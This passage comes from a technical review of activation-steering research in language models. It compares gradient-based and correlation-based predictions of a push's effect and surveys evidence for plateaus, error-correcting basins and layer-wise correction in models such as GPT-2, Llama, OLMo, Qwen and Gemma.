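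None of the three quantities depends on how much the activations naturally vary along the direction. For example, if the output is $f=h_1$ and a second coordinate, $h_2$, has no effect, the leading direction is $h_1$ whether $h_1$ accounts for nearly all the variance or almost none. Ostrow and colleagues prove this for average Jacobians in general. The measurements of Gurnee and colleagues are consistent with it, as combinations of lens directions never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

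In practice, the variance in a model's recorded activations gives some indication of where the model is sensitive, but no guarantee. Ostrow and colleagues found that pushes along the directions of greatest variance had larger effects than pushes in random directions. In Qwen3-14B, from about the sixth direction on, these effects were as large as those of pushes along the lens's own directions.

### Comparing gradients with correlations

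Yan and colleagues connect the two routes explicitly by extending the steering formula from one output to the whole Jacobian. For Gaussian activations, the average Jacobian again equals the regression slopes, $\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance matrix of the activations. Otherwise the two differ by

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}-\mathbb{E}[J]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}f)\,r(h)^{\top}\big],$$

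where $r$ is the difference between the true score with respect to the activation and a Gaussian's. This is the Stein residual from the sparse autoencoder experiment, extended to every direction at once. In Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that this error shrank as the source layer approached the final one, and so did the error from approximating a curved function by a straight line. Correlations should therefore be a better substitute for derivatives late in the network.

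Ostrow and colleagues object to the Gaussian argument because a few activation coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This is a good reason not to assume the regression equals the average Jacobian, but the formula for the error doesn't require Gaussian activations.

A bigger difficulty is that Yan and colleagues treat the later output as a function of the activation at a single position. In the earlier shared-topic example, even if every variable is Gaussian, regressing on one earlier position gives a slope of 0.5, while the Jacobian is zero. The slope and the Jacobian can agree only if $h$ includes the activations at all the positions that affect the output.

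The tuned lens fits a linear map from each layer to the model's output distribution, an objective that Gurnee and colleagues call "correlational rather than causal". On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, they found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the final answer. A fitted map can use anything in the activation that predicts the answer, even if the later layers don't use it.

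A Jacobian also covers the directions that a recording of activations misses. Activations lie on a curved surface, and *How to track your tangent space* (2026) separates the directions along this surface from the missed directions, which leave it.

### What correlations are still good for

When the weights are available and the text is fixed, there is little reason to estimate a small push's effect from correlations. The case for using correlations is stronger when a gradient is unavailable, incomplete or takes a lot of compute.

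A closed model is the obvious candidate, but someone who can only send prompts and read replies has no activations to correlate. If a provider shared activations but not gradients, a regression would be possible, with all the errors described above. One exact prediction needs neither. Suppose a user can add a bias to the logit of token $j$ at every step, and can see the probability $p_j$ that the model gave it each time. The score with respect to the bias is then

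$$S=\sum_t\big(1[y_t=j]-p_j(t)\big),$$

where $1[y_t=j]$ is 1 if the model chose token $j$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The covariance of $S$ with any property of the replies gives the effect of a small bias, with no derivative through the network. But changing the odds of one token is much cruder than steering.

Correlations are also useful for long sampled answers, because backpropagation can't pass through the random choice of a word, but the likelihood-ratio identity still applies. Estimates from that identity are noisy, so steering the model and counting the results may take less compute for a single steering vector. The covariance is more useful for comparing thousands of candidate vectors on the same samples.

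The same identity works for outcomes judged outside the model, such as a human rating or whether a program passes its tests, because it needs only the rating, not a derivative of the rater. The alternative is to train a differentiable imitation of the rater, which adds the imitation's mistakes. But ratings are expensive, and small samples may be too noisy to be useful. In the earlier yes-or-no example with 400 tokens, a slope estimated from 500 rated answers would have a standard error of about 0.22, when the true slope is 0.25.

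Which method takes less compute depends on how many outputs matter. For one output, a backward pass on each of 1,000 prompts gives the average gradient for every steering direction, whereas a regression on 4,000 coordinates needs tens of thousands of prompts. For the full table of responses, the regression takes less compute. It can estimate all 4,000 output coordinates from the same tens of thousands of forward passes, while computing them one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes 4 million backward passes. Memory is less of an obstacle. Skifstad and colleagues found that calculating layer Jacobians one vector at a time typically added about 30 per cent to the memory the model already used. The regression is worth using only if its errors are tolerable, and checking them requires computing at least a few gradients.

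Unlike a Jacobian, recordings also show which directions distinguish one kind of prompt from another and how far activations normally vary along them. A researcher can take a candidate direction and a natural push size from the recordings, then use a gradient to predict the effect.

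## Basins and error correction: the response to larger pushes

A gradient predicts the effect of a small push, but Guo and colleagues found that it becomes unreliable once the push is large enough. Steering that visibly changes a model's behaviour often uses a large push. Several groups have measured how the model responds as the push grows, and often it barely reacts at first and then changes abruptly.

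### A flat stretch, then a jump

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, studied this pattern in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differed only in the last token and recorded that token's activation early in the network for each text. They then moved from one activation to the other in small steps. At each step, they put the intermediate activation into the model and measured how close the output was to the outputs for the two texts. For some pairs of texts, the output changed at a fairly steady rate. For others, it stayed close to the first text's output, switched within a short stretch, and then stayed close to the second's, forming two flat regions called plateaus.

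The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper as more layers separated the push from the measurement. To find the cause, Shinkle and Heimersheim froze one type of component at a time, fixing its output at its average over all the steps. Freezing the feedforward blocks, which process each position separately, removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention made little difference. The feedforward blocks' Jacobians were also largest at the jump.

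A mild nonlinearity produces this shape if enough layers repeat it. Suppose each layer adds $(x-x^3)/4$ to one coordinate, $x$, of the residual stream. Each layer then leaves the values $-1$ and $1$ unchanged. A small deviation from either value halves at every layer, while a small deviation from 0 grows by a quarter. The table shows what 16 layers do to an activation that starts at $-1$. The regression is fitted to recordings in which $x=-1$ for half the prompts and $x=1$ for the other half.

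| Push | Actual change after 16 layers | Change predicted by the regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 1.99 | 1.10 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gradient at $-1$ is about 0.000015, which predicts the first two rows well but does not reveal the boundary at 0. The regression is right only for a push of 2, which moves the activation exactly to the other recorded value.

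### Basins around natural activations

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for such regions in larger models. Most of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They started from an activation $x$ and a direction $u$ of length one at right angles to it, and drew a circle of activations that all have the same length as $x$:

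$$\gamma(\theta)=\lVert x\rVert\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\cos\theta+u\sin\theta\right).$$

They passed the circle through a block of one or more layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle $\theta$ changed. This speed is $\lVert J\,\gamma'(\theta)\rVert$, where $J$ is the block's Jacobian at $\gamma(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$, it equals the size of the linear response to a push along $u$, multiplied by the length of $x$. The speeds along the circle therefore show how the linear response changes as the activation moves away from its natural value. The earlier comparisons used Jacobians only at natural activations.

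In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations lay in regions of low speed, and speed peaked about 90 degrees away on either side. Finlayson and colleagues call these regions attracting basins, but low speed means only that neighbouring points spread out less than points elsewhere on the circle, not that they converge. When a circle containing two natural activations was passed through several layers, the two usually lay in separate basins with a barrier of high speed between them.

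This explains the flat response and the jump. The total change in the output is at most the speed added up along the path, so a push that stays inside a basin changes the output little. Most of the change comes from crossing the barrier. Beyond it, the speed falls again and pushing further adds little.

### Same mean and covariance, different treatment

Finlayson and colleagues then compared natural activations with synthetic ones. For each layer, they calculated the mean and covariance matrix of a sample of natural activations and drew synthetic ones from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If these statistics determined the model's response, the model should respond to both sets in the same way.

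One test measured how much an activation's length changes as it passes through a block. Natural activations grew modestly, while synthetic ones often shrank. Shrinking is unlikely to happen by accident, because the layers have to add a vector that points against the activation, and two unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

The other test measured the height of the barrier between two activations. Pairs of Gaussian activations generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. The table shows how well each measure distinguished natural activations from Gaussian ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen natural example ranks above a randomly chosen Gaussian one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

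| Model | Length growth, best layer | Length growth, worst layer | Barrier between pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives earlier evidence of this kind from a smaller model. It reports that activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features lacked the plateaus found around real activations.

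So the mean and covariance alone do not determine how the model treats the activations. This result does not directly refute the Gaussian formula for steering, because that formula also uses the covariance between activations and output, which could differ between the natural and Gaussian activations. But the formula is guaranteed to be exact only for Gaussian activations, and at some layers the model distinguishes natural activations from Gaussian ones almost perfectly.

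The comparison is stronger evidence that second-order statistics miss the boundaries, which matter for large pushes, than that they give the wrong slope for small ones. In a single layer, the speed at the activation did not separate natural from synthetic activations. Growth in length does not measure the response to a push, and the barriers lie some distance from the activations.

### Steering from one basin to another

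Finlayson and colleagues next looked at refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. When the model answered "Why is the sky blue?", the activation at each token of the reply lay in a basin, and many tokens had a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. When it refused to explain how to poison someone, the activations lay in a basin on the refusal side, often with a shallower basin on the other side.

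They then asked about the sky again and steered only the first token of the reply, moving its activation into the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later tokens also tended to lie in refusal basins. This is a single example, and the later activations may have been there because the model was continuing a refusal it had already begun to write.

A larger test used language, because a single token often reveals which language the model is writing. The vector was the difference between the average layer 16 activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia in Llama 3.1 8B. Maps of expansion around English, Chinese and Greek activations showed one basin for each language, with the English basin much larger than the other two. A linear response has equal and opposite effects for $d$ and $-d$, but because the basins differ in size, leaving English could take a larger push than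 returning to it.

The table gives the percentage of tokens for which the steered model's most probable next token was Chinese, and the percentage for which it was clearly not Chinese. The remaining predictions, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Each test set had 10,000 tokens of English text.

| Choice of strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text |
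| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means at its original length | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| One strength tuned on 1,000 activations | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best strength for each token, chosen afterwards | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method measures the speed along the steering direction for each activation and moves the activation to the lowest point of the next basin. It beat the tuned fixed strength in every column. Finlayson and colleagues report a 19 per cent reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4 per cent increase in Chinese ones, which are relative changes on the other web text. On Wikipedia the improvement was about one percentage point or less, and tuning a fixed strength had already brought most of the benefit. The adaptive method was also still 10 points short of the best possible rate of Chinese tokens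 there.

Even a small gain is some evidence that the position of the basins helps predict where a large push will take effect, because the method chose each strength without using the language of the steered output. But finding the basins requires running the model on many displaced activations, so this is not a prediction from unperturbed recordings.

### How layers counteract a push

The idea that language models undo disturbances began with ablation experiments. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that when they removed one component, later components often compensated, and they called this self-repair. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) described regions where small changes to an activation hardly affect the output, except at the borders, where the output is highly sensitive. The regions became more distinct as training progressed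 and as model size increased.

More recent work finds correction in ordinary runs, with nothing removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, but layers further apart did not.

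Researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution before the next layer read it, to check that the next layer was reacting to it. The next layer opposed a stronger contribution more and a weaker one less, nearly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer sometimes added a little of it back. The correction began to weaken when the contribution was raised beyond double strength.

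The Jacobian gives more detail. Let $J$ now describe only what a layer adds, so that a push $\delta$ becomes $\delta+J\delta$. For a direction $v$ of length one, the amount of the push left along $v$ is

$$1+v^{\top}Jv .$$

If $v^{\top}Jv=-1$, the layer completely removes the push along $v$. Patrawala and colleagues examined the fifty directions in which the previous layer's contribution was largest, which together accounted for at least 15 per cent of its variance. The values of $v^{\top}Jv$ clustered around 0 where there was no correction. Where there was correction, they clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the layer removed pushes along some directions and reinforced them along others.

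Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that steering may need extreme strengths because it has to overcome this correction. The part of the correction that is proportional to the push is a linear response, so the Jacobian already includes it. This part makes the push less effective but does not produce a jump. Their mechanism is also not necessary for plateaus, since they did not find it in GPT-2, and Shinkle and Heimersheim found plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

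A push can also disappear along its original direction and still have an effect. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the tokens of one sentence. They compared runs with and without the vector and found that the difference along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers.

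Yet when they asked the model which of ten sentences had received the vector, it answered correctly up to 88 per cent of the time when they injected it at layer 2, compared with 10 per cent by chance. In a version with five sentences, they decoded an answer from the last token's activation at different layers, and accuracy rose from 28 per cent at layer 4 to 72 per cent at layer 20. Attention had carried information about the push to another position while the original trace was fading, so measuring only what remains of the vector would understate the response.

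### Feature directions and random directions

If layers suppressed every disturbance equally, they would erase useful signals along with errors. Theorists have argued that a model representing more features than it has dimensions must protect feature directions, because each active feature causes small, unwanted activity along the others. The model would have to suppress this unwanted activity while preserving real features.

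Heimersheim and Mendel reported early evidence of such a difference in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), where a push towards another real activation affected the output more than a push in a random direction. However, an update to their post says that a flaw in the baseline may explain much of the difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a more careful comparison. They turned an activation at layer 2 towards one direction, then towards another, and then towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how large each push had to be before the response near the end of the network crossed a threshold. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the sizes needed for each direction alone, and let $a$ and $b$ be the two components of a mixed push that just reaches the threshold. They fitted

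$$\left(\frac{a}{r_1}\right)^p+\left(\frac{b}{r_2}\right)^p=1.$$

If the response is linear and the two directions have unrelated effects downstream, $p$ is 2. A larger $p$ means mixtures are less effective than pure directions.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median was 2.30 for directions from contrasting prompts, such as male versus female, and 2.19 for sparse autoencoder features. It was 2.02 for random directions and 1.97 for the directions of greatest variance. The most useful control was a set of directions made by averaging the differences between randomly paired activations. These have the covariance of real activations but represent no particular concept, and their median was also 2.02. This is a second case in which covariance does not determine the response. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models.

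The effect is small, however. An equal mixture needs a push $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as large as it would with $p=2$, or about 5 per cent larger for $p=2.3$. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true $p$ is higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from those features.

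They also point out that plateaus need not be a sign of error correction, because the layers might be returning activations to a curved surface on which natural activations lie, without protecting any particular direction. A high $p$ also doesn't show that a direction is a feature, since a search for the directions with the highest $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

High variance is also an unreliable guide to importance. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) found that the many low-variance directions were necessary for generating text, even though most of them were only weakly related to the next token.

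### Does a log-odds scale restore linearity?

A flat response followed by a steep rise can have a simpler cause than basins. If steering changes a logit in proportion to the steering strength, the softmax makes the probability of the behaviour an S-shaped function of that strength. The curve is flat when the behaviour's probability is near 0, steep near one half and flat again near 1.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes such curves. The experimenters asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, and measured the probability of the answer that fitted a given persona, such as a psychopathic one. They varied the steering strength $m$ and the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, and fitted

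$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants. For strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Log odds therefore extend the range over which a single slope is useful, as they do for a push to one token's logit.

The fit supports only limited conclusions about linear response. The straight line in $m$ is an assumption of the model, and a high correlation across data in which $N$ also varies does not strictly test it. The slope $a$ also came from steered runs. To predict it from unsteered runs, we would need a gradient or one of the correlations described earlier.

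The straight line also fails for large pushes. It held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two others. Beyond those ranges, the log odds returned towards zero, leaving the model about equally likely to say yes or no. A change of scale can remove the curvature caused by the softmax, but not that caused by earlier layers.

We can distinguish the two causes by measuring the log odds. If only the softmax is responsible, the log odds change steadily while the probability stays flat, but if a basin is responsible, the log odds also stay flat and then jump. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured plateaus in the logits and in intermediate-layer activations, which are computed before the final softmax, so the softmax cannot explain them.

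The persona data do not rule out basins, because the fit used averages over many prompts, and each prompt might have its boundary at a different steering strength. If each small increase in strength moves another 1 per cent of prompts across a boundary, the average changes steadily even though each prompt's response jumps. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem concerns such averages, so it can hold for a collection of prompts even where a linear approximation fails for each one.

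### Basins and the overestimated effects

Basins would explain why regressions across prompts overestimate the effect of small pushes. These regressions compare activations in different basins, where outputs differ widely, whereas a small push leaves an activation inside its basin, where the output hardly changes. This could account for the large Stein residuals that Guo and colleagues measured, and for much of the gap between the regressions' predictions and the actual effects.

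Correction produces such a gap only if later layers suppress small departures from an activation more strongly than they suppress the differences between natural activations. If they cancelled 90 per cent of every change along some direction, they would also cancel 90 per cent of the natural differences between prompts along it. The regression would then include the weakened effect and predict the push correctly. If the layers do suppress small departures more strongly, we would expect to see barriers between natural activations.

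But nobody has measured the basins and the gap on the same prompts. Finlayson and colleagues sampled tokens from unrelated documents, whereas Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which might share a basin. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations. Omitted variables also contributed to the gap, and they can do so even in a linear model with no basins.

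When Guo and colleagues scaled the push to a feature's highest recorded activation, the gradient predicted the right sign of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that size, its prediction was off by more than half for most of them. This result doesn't show whether activations were leaving their basins, because any smooth response curve that bends gradually would produce the same pattern.

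A direct test could use the same groups of prompts. For each pair of prompts in a group, an experimenter would draw a circle through the two activations, pass it through the later layers and measure the barrier. They would also compare the actual change in output between the two prompts with the change the gradient predicts for the same displacement. If basins cause the overestimate, the actual and predicted changes should agree for pairs without a barrier and differ more as the barrier gets higher. If they differ just as much without a barrier, something other than basins must explain most of the overestimate.
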